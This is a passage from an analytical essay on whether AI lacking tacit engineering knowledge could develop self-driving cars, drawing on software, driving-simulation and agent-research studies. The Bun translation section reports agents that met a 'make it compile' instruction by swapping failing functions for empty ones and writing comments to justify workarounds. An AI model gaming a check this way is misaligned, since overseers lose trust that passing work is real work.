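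Her best evidence comes from research on software architecture, the overall design of a program. Several papers at a 2026 conference used AI to reconstruct the design of programs from their code. Shaw reports that they mostly succeeded in finding the parts and their dependencies, but mostly failed to find the ideas behind the arrangement. We would expect this when the same code could have several explanations. Suppose a car's software waits a tenth of a second before it trusts a new radar reading. The engineers may have added the delay because of a faulty batch of sensors or a test that went wrong, or as a stopgap that they forgot to remove. An AI would have to ask someone or run a test to find out whether it can safely delete the delay.

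Shaw also remembers visiting a chemical plant that had just installed a central control room. The screens gave the operators data from all over the plant, but less control than the company had expected. Experienced operators used to notice trouble as they walked around the plant, from a new smell, a change in the sound or a whiff of oil, and they couldn't do this from the control room. An AI connected only to the same screens would have the same difficulty. The company could install microphones and gas detectors, but someone would first have to realise that the operators had been relying on sound and smell.

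Some of Shaw's cases are as hard for people as for machines. In an example she takes from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, engineers told programmers that if a fault occurred, the computer controlling a chemical reactor should leave all controlled variables as they were. The engineers meant the reactor's temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought they meant settings in the software, such as the position of the valve that let in the catalyst. A fault occurred just after the valve had opened, the program left it open, and the reactor overheated. Asking the engineers what they meant would have prevented the accident.

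Shaw cites Jan-Philipp Steghöfer and Markus Borg, who argue that the reasons for a design will never be in the code and that only people can create meaningful abstractions of complex systems. The first claim is plausible for code alone, but companies also have emails, meeting notes and records of old faults. Shaw mentions a commercial tool, Unblocked, that tries to reconstruct a project's context from such records. It needs access to all the internal discussions, which depends on permission as much as technology. The claim about people is much stronger, and the failures at one conference don't establish it. Shaw gives no measurement of how much context is implicit and how much is tacit, although the proportion matters a great deal.

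### What happened at Ford

Shaw, citing the BBC, also says that Ford tried to replace people with AI, lost critical knowledge and was trying to hire senior engineers back. Rosenholtz's *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short* attributes the story to a Bloomberg report. TTNews' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short* reports the remarks executives made on a call with reporters in June 2026.

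Kumar Galhotra, Ford's chief operating officer, said the company had relied more and more on automated quality systems without getting the results it wanted. Charles Poon, who runs vehicle hardware engineering, admitted that Ford had mistakenly thought it could introduce AI, feed in its design requirements and get a high-quality product. Over three years, Ford hired 350 veteran engineers, many of them former employees and others from suppliers. They trained younger staff, led meetings about possible faults and reprogrammed the AI tools.

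Neither executive is quoted as saying that Ford had dismissed engineers because of AI. In its own article about its quality programme, Ford (2026) mentions roughly 300 veteran engineers who review designs every week, but does not say that AI failed. The company later told Rosenholtz that it had added the 350 specialists through "internal promotions or new talent", which does not sound much like rehiring people whom AI had replaced.

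Ford's quality ranking among mainstream brands rose from tenth to first in a year, in a survey of new-car buyers by the research firm J.D. Power. Nobody outside Ford can tell how much the veterans contributed to this, because according to the company's article, it had also merged several departments, replaced about two thirds of the senior leaders in its industrial operations, and begun to test its software in hundreds of thousands of simulated situations.

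The case still supports part of Shaw's argument, because written requirements evidently left out much of what experienced engineers knew. But it also suggests that engineers can pass some of this knowledge to machines. *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Ford still uses AI, including a system that checks hose and electrical connections in 33 plants with more than 1,000 cameras. If the veterans' changes made such tools better, some of their experience is now in the software. Ford has published no figures that would show such an improvement.

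### How much missing context slows people down

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Thomas Kwa and colleagues, 2025) compares how long the same software jobs take people who know a project and people who don't. It uses a small number of real jobs from the code repositories of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Outside contractors took between five and 18 times as long as the maintainers, who look after the code.

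The contractors could read the code, so most of the difference must come from what the maintainers remembered or from differences in skill. The comparison can't separate the two, but the contractors were professionals, and it is hard to explain a difference as large as 18 times by skill alone. Timing the same people on similar jobs in their first week and again after six months would be more informative. Kwa and colleagues also found that the contractors' times were better than the maintainers' at predicting which jobs AI agents could do. In this respect, the agents resembled capable people new to the project. The contractors did finish jobs, though, so the missing context slowed them down but didn't make the work impossible.

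METR's 2025 trial with experienced developers bears less directly on the same point. Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues asked 16 developers to do 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. They actually took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent.

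The researchers found some evidence that unwritten context was one cause of the slowdown. Developers complained that the tools ignored things that anyone familiar with the project would know, and AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well. The larger slowdown on familiar tasks could also have occurred because a developer who already knows the solution has little to gain from any assistant. The researchers also found other likely causes, including the size of the projects and the unreliability of the tools, but the trial's design did not let them measure how much each contributed.

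The slowdown had probably disappeared a year later. METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and published its first estimates in February 2026. Developers from the original trial now took 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Newly recruited developers took 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include zero, but METR thought the true savings were probably larger, because 30 to 50 per cent of the developers had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

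The projects' maintainers had still not written down everything they knew, so the newer tools must have needed less of that unwritten knowledge or found more of it themselves. An AI agent that searches the whole repository, reads old discussions and runs the tests can recover much of what Shaw calls implicit context. The trial does not show whether the newer tools did this, but it makes the 2025 result weak evidence that unwritten knowledge sets a fixed limit.

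### Novices in a laboratory

Software engineers work mostly on a screen, but laboratory work also requires manual skill, so it is a harder test of whether a language model can pass on practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over the summer of 2025, they all attempted a series of standard biology laboratory tasks. One group could use the internet and language models, and the other only the internet.

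Language models made no clear difference to how many people completed the core sequence of tasks. Four of the 77 people with the models completed it (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The group with the models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with the models and 55.3 per cent without, but even this could be chance (P = 0.059). Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have helped a good deal or done slight harm.

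Only nine people completed the sequence, so the trial could not have detected a moderate effect on completion. Models have also improved since mid-2025. Because no group had an experienced teacher at the bench, we can't tell from the trial how much of the difficulty came from lacking tacit knowledge that a teacher would have passed on. Novices might have needed weeks of practice no matter who advised them.

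The models in this trial had presumably learned from many written protocols, but they had no information about what a participant was doing with her hands unless she described or photographed it. Collins's physicists learned about the short wire because they stood in front of a working laser. Engineers building self-driving cars do similar hands-on work when a camera mount vibrates or a connector lets in water. An AI could direct a technician to check these things, but it would depend on what she noticed and thought worth reporting.

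### Recording people at work

AI developers have begun to collect the kind of knowledge that published text leaves out. In January 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI, working with the training-data company Handshake AI, was asking contractors for real work from their current and past jobs. Contractors were to describe the tasks they had been given and upload the actual documents, spreadsheets or code they had produced, not summaries. OpenAI told them to remove confidential and personal information first. It wanted to use the work to compare AI agents with human professionals.

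Other recordings capture the work as it happens. Reuters reported in April 2026 that Meta would install software on its US employees' computers to record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and to take occasional screenshots. Meta wanted the data to train AI agents that use computers the way people do.

OpenAI's 2022 paper *Video PreTraining* showed how much a machine can learn from such logs. Bowen Baker and colleagues recorded the screens, keys and mouse movements of contractors playing the video game Minecraft. From about 2,000 hours of these recordings, a network learned to infer a player's key presses and mouse movements from video alone. The team used it to label about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the internet with those actions, then trained a second network to imitate the players. After further training by reinforcement learning, the second network could make diamond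 tools, which takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes and about 24,000 actions, without anyone having to explain how. But nearly everything a Minecraft player acts on is on the screen, while an engineer may act on things the logs would miss, such as a conversation at lunch.

Finished files like those OpenAI requested would capture only a little relational knowledge. They contain the request and the result, but usually not the versions the author threw away or her reason for preferring the last one. Removing confidential details also removes some of what an outsider would most need to know. Screen and keyboard logs capture more, because they also record habits that people never think to mention. If an engineer always opens the same graph of braking forces before she approves a build, a log would record that, and an AI could learn to look at the graph too. The AI would still have to guess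 what she was looking for unless she wrote it down or someone asked her.

Computer logs capture almost no somatic (bodily) knowledge beyond the use of a mouse and keyboard. Instruments can record the results of other physical skills. For example, a test car can store every movement of the steering wheel. A machine can use such a record without moving like a person, just as a computer can apply Polanyi's rule for balancing a bicycle without having a cyclist's muscles.

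Collective knowledge is harder to judge. Messages and code reviews contain much of it, such as how much evidence a team expects before it trusts a new sensor, or whose objection is enough to stop a release. Language models have learned many conventions of politeness and argument from text alone, which counts against Collins's view that a machine would have to live in a society to learn them. But written records lag behind changes in a team's conventions. After a serious accident, a team may become far more cautious within a day, and most people in the building will know it before anyone updates a document.

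The engineer who didn't like the way the car took a bend probably left a partial record of why. A log of her computer might show that she replayed the video of the bend four times and then typed "hold". If she was in the passenger seat and felt the car lurch, the log would contain nothing about the lurch, but the car's motion sensors probably recorded it. An AI with access to both the log and the sensor data could start to look for a connection between them.

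## Collecting new data and learning on the job

No archive of recordings from driverless cars existed for the teams in DARPA's 2004 desert race to study. They mounted sensors on their vehicles, drove them and saved the recordings. Google's engineers did the same on public roads from 2009. The strongest answer to the data-access reply is that these people collected the data themselves, so an AI with their intelligence could too if somebody let it use cars and roads. On this view, access to the world matters far more to the AI than access to human records.

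### What collecting takes

The engineers started with slightly more knowledge than this answer implies. They had all spent years in traffic and knew what a pedestrian looks like just before stepping off the kerb. But they couldn't load that knowledge into a car, so they still had to record pedestrians. A human-level AI would presumably also know a good deal about pedestrians, if only from text and video.

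Collecting driving data takes vehicles, permission, money and time. A defender of the data-access reply can say that an AI has none of these, but human engineers had no test fleet either until an employer paid for one. The defender has to explain why an owner would give a fleet to a team of people and refuse it to an equally able machine. The owner might not trust the machine, or a regulator might insist on a person who can answer for accidents. These reasons are sensible, but they concern trust and law, and a change of policy could remove them without any advance in getting data into machines.

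Test driving probably takes up only a small part of the time needed to develop a self-driving car. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research institute RAND, reports that Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode from 2009 to 2015, by which time the fleet had 55 vehicles. At 25 miles an hour, 55 cars running day and night could cover that distance in 39 days. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, the test drivers would have cost about a million dollars. The fleet was presumably smaller at first, and cars need servicing, but Google must have spent most of the six years analyzing the recordings and changing the cars. An AI that did this work faster could save a lot of time.

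### How many miles it takes to prove a car safe

Some of the driving is harder to speed up. Before a company lets its cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, it wants to know that they kill people no more often than human drivers do, but deaths are so rare per mile that counting them takes a very long time.

Kalra and Paddock start from the American rate in 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Call the rate per mile F, so F = 0.0000000109. If a fleet has this rate, its chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − F, and its chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. Suppose the fleet does drive n miles without a death. To be 95 per cent confident that its true rate is no worse than F, the company needs n to be large enough that a fleet with rate F would have had only a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record:

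(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3.0 / F ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would cover 21.9 million miles a year (100 × 25 × 24 × 365), so they would need about 12.5 years.

Cars safer than human drivers often fail this test. The test is designed so that a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has only a 5 per cent chance of passing. A fleet twice as safe has a 22 per cent chance, and one ten times as safe has a 74 per cent chance. If one death occurs during the test, the distance needed for the same confidence rises to about 435 million miles.

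Kalra and Paddock also worked out the distances for injuries and crashes, which are much more common, and for two more demanding questions:

| What the company wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
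| What the rate is, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than human drivers', if it is really 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A larger fleet would cover the distance sooner. Ten thousand cars could drive 275 million miles in 46 days, and Waymo's fleet would take about 16 months at its early 2026 pace. Waymo's driverless total had almost reached 275 million miles by the middle of that year. But those miles don't amount to the test that Kalra and Paddock describe, because Waymo kept changing its software and drove mostly in a few cities, while the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is an average for all American roads. A large fleet also exposes more people to an unproven car. If the cars were ten times as deadly as human drivers, 275 million miles would bring about 30 deaths, though a company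 would have to stop long before that.

A company can also count injuries instead of deaths. There were about 70 reported injuries for every death in 2013, so evidence about injuries builds up much faster. This assumes that a self-driving car's crashes are fatal about as often as a human driver's. A car that almost never hit anything but occasionally failed to detect a stationary lorry at full speed would have a very low injury rate but a high death rate. Engineers can check for this by examining the speed of each impact, and clever ones will do it better, but they still have to rely on the assumption.

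Simulation can reduce the need for road testing the most, because a computer can replay one near miss thousands of times with small changes. But if simulated pedestrians never run back for a dropped toy, even a billion simulated miles won't show how the car responds when a real pedestrian does. Correcting the simulator requires observing real streets. Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation, pilot studies and other methods, but expected some uncertainty to remain no matter what testers did.

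If a regulator accepts only deaths per mile on real roads as evidence, greater intelligence cannot reduce the number of miles required. That number depends on how rare deaths are, so a thousand copies of a brilliant engineer would have to wait as long as one. Working faster could even lengthen the wait, because every important change to the software raises the question of whether the earlier miles still count.

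But human engineers never met this standard before they launched. Waymo carried the public without drivers for more than two years before it reached a million driverless miles, which is less than 0.5% of the distance in the calculation. Regulators and managers relied on other evidence. The RAND figures therefore give good reason to doubt that any AI could produce a car proven to this standard in a month, but they don't give any reason to think that it would fail to do what human engineers did.

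### A driver that practised against itself

An AI could also make its own data. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving model at Apple without any recordings of human driving. It learned through self-play, in which the other road users are copies of the learner and improve as it does. Their simulator, Gigaflow, ran 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. One network controlled all the cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians.

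Each simulated road user started at a random place and tried to reach a series of random destinations. It gained reward for arriving and lost reward for collisions, running red lights and accelerating too sharply. The researchers weighted these differently for each road user, so some drove cautiously, others were likely to run red lights, and a few were willing to drive against the traffic. No driver could see the others' weights, so the network had to learn to cope with all these ways of driving.

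A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the stated rate of less than $5 per million kilometres, the run cost less than $8,000. At first the cars left their lanes and crashed. In one test scene, an obstruction forced several lanes of traffic into one. The cars nearest the open lane were the first to learn to get through, and those in the farthest lane still failed most of the time after five billion steps. After 100 billion steps, or about 90 million kilometres, all the cars merged reliably.

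Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the network on three standard driving benchmarks, two of them built from recordings of real traffic. It beat the best earlier system on each, even though those systems had been trained or designed for that benchmark. On the benchmark with Waymo's recordings, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenes. The researchers judged that only five were both avoidable and the network's fault. In most of the others, a simulated car swerved into the network's car or the scene began with the vehicles already touching. The researchers were judging their own system, but they published videos of the failures so that others could check.

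The Apple team's simulated cars averaged more than three million kilometres between incidents, while American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. The comparison is weak evidence about real roads, because the other road users in the test were copies of the same network, all set to put safety first, and the researchers had reduced the random disturbances used in training. *CaRL* (2025) warns that fast simulators leave things out, so they may be easier to drive in than the simulators they approximate. It therefore recommends testing on the originals, as the Apple team did. *CaRL* also reports nearly the same score as the Apple team on one of the benchmarks, 93.1 against 93.8, with a thousandth as many simulated steps, although it used a similar amount of computation in total because its simulator was slower.

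### How much human knowledge was left in

The Apple team used no human driving data but relied heavily on human knowledge. People drew the eight maps, with their lanes, stop lines and traffic lights, programmed how vehicles move, and decided that running a red light was bad and driving in the middle of the lane was good. The team also left out almost all of perception by giving the network the positions and speeds of nearby road users, with some noise added. A real car has to extract these from camera images and laser reflections, and developers use most of their labelled recordings for this task. The teacher program that Rowe and colleagues used to train drivers with cameras is one attempt to close this gap.

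The engineers' own work is more relevant to Shah's question. Once the cars rarely crashed, errors in the simulator caused a large share of the remaining incidents. The engineers watched videos of these incidents to tell driving mistakes from simulator errors. Many cars that seemed to have left the road had only crossed gaps in the digital map, some less than a millimetre wide, so the engineers made the simulator ignore these gaps. They also wrote tools to find such faults and a simpler version of the simulator that could train a driver in 20 minutes. The network could not have learned from simulated driving that the map was wrong, so someone had to suspect the simulator. A human-level AI would need to do the same.

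Practice among copies also doesn't teach a car traffic conventions. Identical drivers can agree on a rule that nobody else follows. *SPACeR* (2025) names this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, point out that a car rewarded only for arriving safely may learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. They counted nine separately tuned terms in the reward that the Apple team described as minimal.

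They tried to replace this tuning with a small amount of human driving. Their reward had two parts, one point for reaching the destination and minus one for a collision or for leaving the road. They also trained a small network by behaviour cloning on human driving, then penalised the self-play driver for departing from what that network would do:

loss = self-play loss + λ · (average divergence from the cloned driver)

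The number λ sets how strongly the human example influences the self-play driver. The average covers situations that the self-play driver gets into, so the example affects its driving even in situations where no human had driven.

They tested the resulting driver among recorded human road users. When trained by pure self-play, it caused a collision in 2.1 per cent of scenes. Adding 30 minutes of human driving data cut this to 0.7 per cent, and 30 hours did no better, at 0.8. A leading imitation system trained on 52 days of driving caused collisions in 1.6 per cent. But with the 30 minutes of data, the driver left the road more often than with pure self-play, in 1.4 per cent of scenes against 0.6, and the share of trips it completed safely hardly changed. The recorded people also could not react to the driver, so the test could not show how they would have responded to an odd manoeuvre. Even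 pure self-play used some human recordings, because the maps, starting positions and destinations all came from Waymo's data.

A newcomer may therefore need much less recorded driving than the companies have, at least for deciding where to steer. Getting the method to work on a particular city's roads is a separate problem. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes a project that hopes to use self-play for cars in Tartu, Estonia. The project's drivers performed worse than Apple's, although it did not aim to match Apple's scores, and much of the paper analyses where they failed.

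### The era of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton made a general case for this way of learning. They argued that AI was running short of useful human data and that future agents would learn mostly from the results of their own actions, in streams of experience lasting months or years. They wanted the reward to come from measurable effects in the world, such as a student's exam results, because a person who scores an action before seeing its effects can reward only what she already recognises as good.

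Self-play driving supports part of this thesis. The Apple network learned to drive well without examples, and it drove farther in training than any human could in a lifetime. But people built the simulator it trained in and chose its reward. Silver and Sutton's agents would learn from the real world, where experience is slower and more expensive to gather. The simulated drivers needed 90 million kilometres of practice to merge reliably, while a teenager can do it after some lessons.

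The difference is even greater for an engineer's decisions. A company may learn only after three years whether it chose the right sensors. A system that needed a thousand such results would have to wait 3,000 years to get them one after another, or collect them from a thousand companies at once. Human engineers learn something useful from one expensive failure, partly because they can work out why it happened. An AI that learned from real engineering projects would need to learn as much from each one, and simulated driving gives little evidence about whether it could.

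### Learning for years with fixed weights

People also get better at their jobs over the years. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, and says that most current AI systems do not have it built in. A language model normally starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones. Developers can give it a file of notes, but its weights do not change after training.

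Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in March 2026 that an AI cannot gain the ability to learn on the job through imitation. His example is a program that learns the video game Breakout by trial and error, starting with random moves and changing its weights as it practices. Suppose developers record its progress over a million rounds of practice and train a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict each move. They then stop updating the transformer's weights and let it continue the game. Byrnes does not expect the transformer to keep improving for another ten million moves, as the original program would, and come to play in ways that were absent from its training data.

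Byrnes's reason is that the original stores what it learns in its weights, and each change builds on earlier ones. The imitator has to reproduce the effect of millions of these changes with its activations, the temporary values it computes while reading its input. An ideal learner that could search every possible computer program would find the original's learning rule and run it, but a real transformer can only find the closest match among the calculations it can do. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find out what millions of learning steps produce is to carry them out and actually update the weights. A system that does this has its own learning method and is no longer only imitating.

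If he is right, an imitator trained on the records of an engineer's career might imitate her well as a beginner and as an expert, but it could not reproduce how she got from one to the other. It would therefore have trouble going beyond the point where the records end.

Byrnes illustrates this with a thought experiment about linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. Developers remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a language model's training data. They then put several textbooks on the subject into the model's context window, the text it can read at one time, and ask hard questions whose answers aren't in the books. Byrnes predicts that the model will fail. Understanding an eigenvector requires understanding how a matrix multiplies a vector, which requires knowing what a matrix is. The model's weights stay the same as it reads, whereas a student who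 spends weeks on the books changes her brain as she goes, so a sentence that meant nothing to her in the first week makes sense in the fourth.

### Notes, practice and new weights

The most natural reply is that the model can write notes. A transformer processes text through a fixed stack of layers, and information moves only upwards, so the number of layers limits how many steps of reasoning can build on one another before the model produces a word. But that word is then fed back into the first layer, and the model can continue from there. One critic suggested that the model could work out what a matrix is, write an explanation suited to itself, and later use that explanation to learn about eigenvectors.

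Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain good explanations, and that the notes are just more text like them, which the model has to make sense of again for every word it writes. Little information also passes from one word to the next. If a model chooses from 100,000 possible words or parts of words, each choice can carry at most about 17 bits from the network's last layer back to its first, while the values inside the network hold vastly more. The critic granted that current models are bad at this kind of learning, but thought that reinforcement learning could teach them to write better notes, try several explanations and notice when one had not worked.

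This exchange doesn't settle the question. Models solve harder problems when they write out their reasoning, so the written text must carry useful intermediate results. But they mostly reason with concepts already stored in their weights from training, as Byrnes would expect. He says nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. It would require training a large model from scratch on carefully filtered text, and a success would directly refute his prediction.

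Another critic said that the same argument, made ten years earlier, would have ruled out models that can do eight hours of a programmer's work, since a person learns about an unfamiliar project in that time. Byrnes replied that the models had not needed to learn in his sense, because someone who had read two billion lines of code could do such tasks by combining what she already knew. This is plausible, but it makes his claim harder to test, because after any success he can say that the task needed no new concepts. The linear algebra experiment avoids this problem by fixing in advance what the model does not know.

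Researchers have also tried to train transformers on records of other programs learning, hoping the transformers would pick up the learning process itself. Byrnes thinks these experiments show much less than the researchers claim. He wants to see a transformer discover a better strategy than any in the records. A transformer that only reaches the original program's level faster may have copied that program's final strategy, just as someone who has watched a friend beat a difficult video game opponent can do it on her second attempt. One of his critics offered a graph as a counterexample but later agreed that it did not settle the point.

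The third kind of reply is to let the weights change. Doc-to-LoRA, which Sakana AI published in February 2026, uses a second network to turn a document directly into a small set of extra weights for a language model, without the many rounds of training normally needed to produce them. The model then holds the document's content in its weights instead of its context window. Byrnes liked the idea but did not accept it as real continual learning, which for him means building new concepts on top of other new concepts for as long as the learner runs. A critic wondered whether the method would meet Byrnes's standard with far more extra weights.

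Companies already update weights slowly, by training new models. An AI agent could work for some months using notes, and its developers could then add records of its successful work to its successor's training data. Earlier sections described the risks of retraining a system on its own successes, but the successor would at least start with its predecessor's results in its weights. Byrnes accepts that a system that kept retraining itself on its own output would count as learning, though he doubts that language models could invent useful new concepts this way. If the AI belonged to an outside developer, the car company would also have to agree to its secrets being trained into weights that its competitors might later rent.

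Byrnes expects somebody to eventually invent a way for machines to learn as people do, and he warned readers against concluding that language models could not lead to superintelligence. His argument is therefore about how to build Shah's AI. An AI with human intelligence would be able to learn over the years, because people can, but developers may not get that ability by training a model to copy people's work and then keeping the weights fixed.

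It is also uncertain how much of this learning is needed to build a self-driving car. The critic who suggested written notes also argued that AI research needs few concepts as foreign as linear algebra would be to Byrnes's imagined model, because the relevant fields already exist. This may hold for cars too. Deep learning transformed the field in the decade after Google began its project in 2009, but a language model whose training text ended that year would have recognised most of the terms in the new papers, since Pomerleau had steered a van with a neural network in 1989. Much of what Google's engineers learned on the job was more specific, such as which sensor failed in the rain or which junction the software handled badly, and an agent could record that in notes. Judgement about which of these problems to tackle first is harder to write down, and may be the part of an engineer's experience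 for which updating the model's weights matters most.

### Measuring what an agent learns

The usual tests of AI systems are badly suited to showing whether a system can learn on the job. Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at Berkeley, complained in a talk to AI engineers that everyone discusses how smart agents are but hardly ever how much they learn. A normal benchmark gives a system separate problems and reports the share it solves, so a system that learned a great deal along the way could get the same score as one that learned nothing. Asawa proposed benchmarks to measure learning, including how an agent copes when the facts behind a task change over time.

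A simple version for an engineering agent would use 100 real jobs from one car company, in the order they arose. One copy of the agent does all of them and may keep notes or update its weights. A fresh copy does only the last ten. If both solve six of those ten, the first copy has learned nothing useful from the other 90, even if six is a good score. If the first copy solves nine, the next step is to test whether it still improves after 1,000 jobs, because notes that help in the first month may become too long or muddled to help in the third year. A company could run the same comparison with a newly hired engineer and an equally able colleague who has been there for years, to see how close the agent's gain from experience comes to a human's.

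## How much of an engineer's work AI agents do in 2026

Today's AI agents fall short of the human-level AI in Shah's objection, but companies and researchers have begun to give them whole projects, and some have published detailed accounts of the results. When an agent fails at a job that human engineers can do, the data-access reply suggests that it lacked an input they had. The reply doesn't explain the failure of an agent that had the same inputs, because that agent lacked ability. Three cases from 2026 involve software, machine-learning research and biology. None involved a vehicle, so they bear on self-driving cars only by analogy.

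### Translating Bun

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents rewrote Bun from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust, in 11 days in May. Bun runs and packages software written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig in a year. Zig leaves programmers to release memory themselves when a program has finished with it, and mistakes in doing this caused memory leaks and crashes in Bun. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the program runs. But Bun had grown to 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner thought three engineers who knew it well would need about a year to rewrite it by hand.

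The agents had nearly everything a human team would have had. They could read all the source code, see the compiler's error messages, and run Bun's own tests, which include more than a million checks and work the same way whatever language Bun is written in. Sumner was also there to take responsibility for the design.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude, Anthropic's language model, how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust. Claude wrote up the results as a guide. Sumner then tried the procedure on three files before starting on all 1,448. One agent translated a file, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth corrected them. The reviewing agents did not see the translator's reasoning and were told to assume the code was wrong. At the busiest times, about 64 agents were working at once.

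The first complete translation did not compile. The agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests. Within two days of the first full test run, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. On 14 May every test passed on all six platforms, and nobody had deleted or skipped any. At Anthropic's list prices, the work would have cost about $165,000.

Sumner wrote little of the code, but he decided to leave Zig, to translate everything at once, and to keep the old structure so his team would still recognise it. He also watched the agents' output for most of the 11 days. When they went wrong, he changed their instructions and let them redo the work. Two minutes into the full run, for example, agents sharing one copy of the code began to discard each other's changes, so he banned the commands responsible. Later, when he asked the agents to make the code compile,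 they replaced functions that had errors with empty ones and wrote long comments to justify workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it, and both habits stopped within a few hours.

The agents may have discarded changes because they didn't know about each other and so had no reason to avoid those commands. But missing information can't explain the empty functions, because the agents had the original functions to translate from. Empty functions were the easiest way to satisfy the instruction, and a competent programmer would have known that Sumner didn't want them.

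The new version also introduced 19 known faults, all since corrected. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In Zig, a certain kind of check runs in every copy of the program, but the Rust check that the agents used is left out of the copies users receive, along with any work done inside it. One of these checks also added a file to a list that Bun needed, so a feature that reloads web pages during development worked in the team's test builds but broke for some users. In another case, an agent put in a temporary number that nobody replaced, although the correct one was in the Zig code. These faults seem to come from carelessness rather than a lack of information, and human programmers make similar ones.

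Sumner has a conflict of interest. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an early version of the company's Claude Fable 5 model. His figure of a year's work for three people is also only an estimate. But outsiders can confirm that the new code is in use. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) searched his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and found the names of 563 Rust files from Bun.

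The port is good evidence that agents can do a very large amount of engineering when they have full access and a reliable way to check the result. But it required unusually little unwritten knowledge. If car software waits a tenth of a second before it acts on a radar reading, an agent translating that software would keep the delay without needing to know the reason for it. The agents also did not have to decide what Bun should do, because they could copy the old version's behavior. A company with working self-driving software could probably use agents to translate it for a new computer, but a newcomer would have no software to translate and no tests to run.

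### Research questions without a test suite

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studies how agents do on work where no test can show when the job is done. Agents tried to answer the central questions of two papers without seeing them. Both papers had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers or remember them from training. One of the researchers behind each paper then graded the agent's version as a conference reviewer would. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

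One question was about the personas, or characters, that a language model can adopt, and how to control them. The other required building a detector that flags when a model that works on tables of data starts to receive data unlike what it had before. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had a computer with open web access, $3,000 to spend on the model, rented graphics processors, and five days, later extended to six. It could start further agents to help and send its drafts to AI reviewers. The human researchers helped set the budgets but gave no hints about promising approaches.

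The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. In the detector project, repeating the experiments on a second model seemed to reverse the main finding, until the agent checked the statistics and found an error. People fixed a fault in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

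Both papers were nonetheless clear rejections. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper scored 2 and the detector paper 1. Viet Nguyen, who graded the detector paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work. David Africa, who graded the persona paper, found the choice of experiments bizarre. But both graders thought the agents had started with reasonable ideas, similar to the graders' own early ones.

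The agents handled those ideas badly, testing them on small or artificial datasets and dropping them as soon as a test failed. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The detector agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent the more than 100 hours it had left on a paper arguing that the task could not be done. AI reviewers criticised draft after draft, but both agents added caveats and narrowed their claims rather than starting again.

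The human researchers had real advantages, as a defender of the data-access reply could point out, including months to work, far more computing time and each other's advice. But the agents did not use all the resources they had. Both spent less than half of their $3,000, and one declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected it again. The AI reviewers had also pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later raised, including the hand-picked examples. In earlier trial runs, the agents had much the same resources, but the model did not reason at length before acting, and the papers were much worse. More thinking therefore probably helped, though the team also changed other things between the runs.

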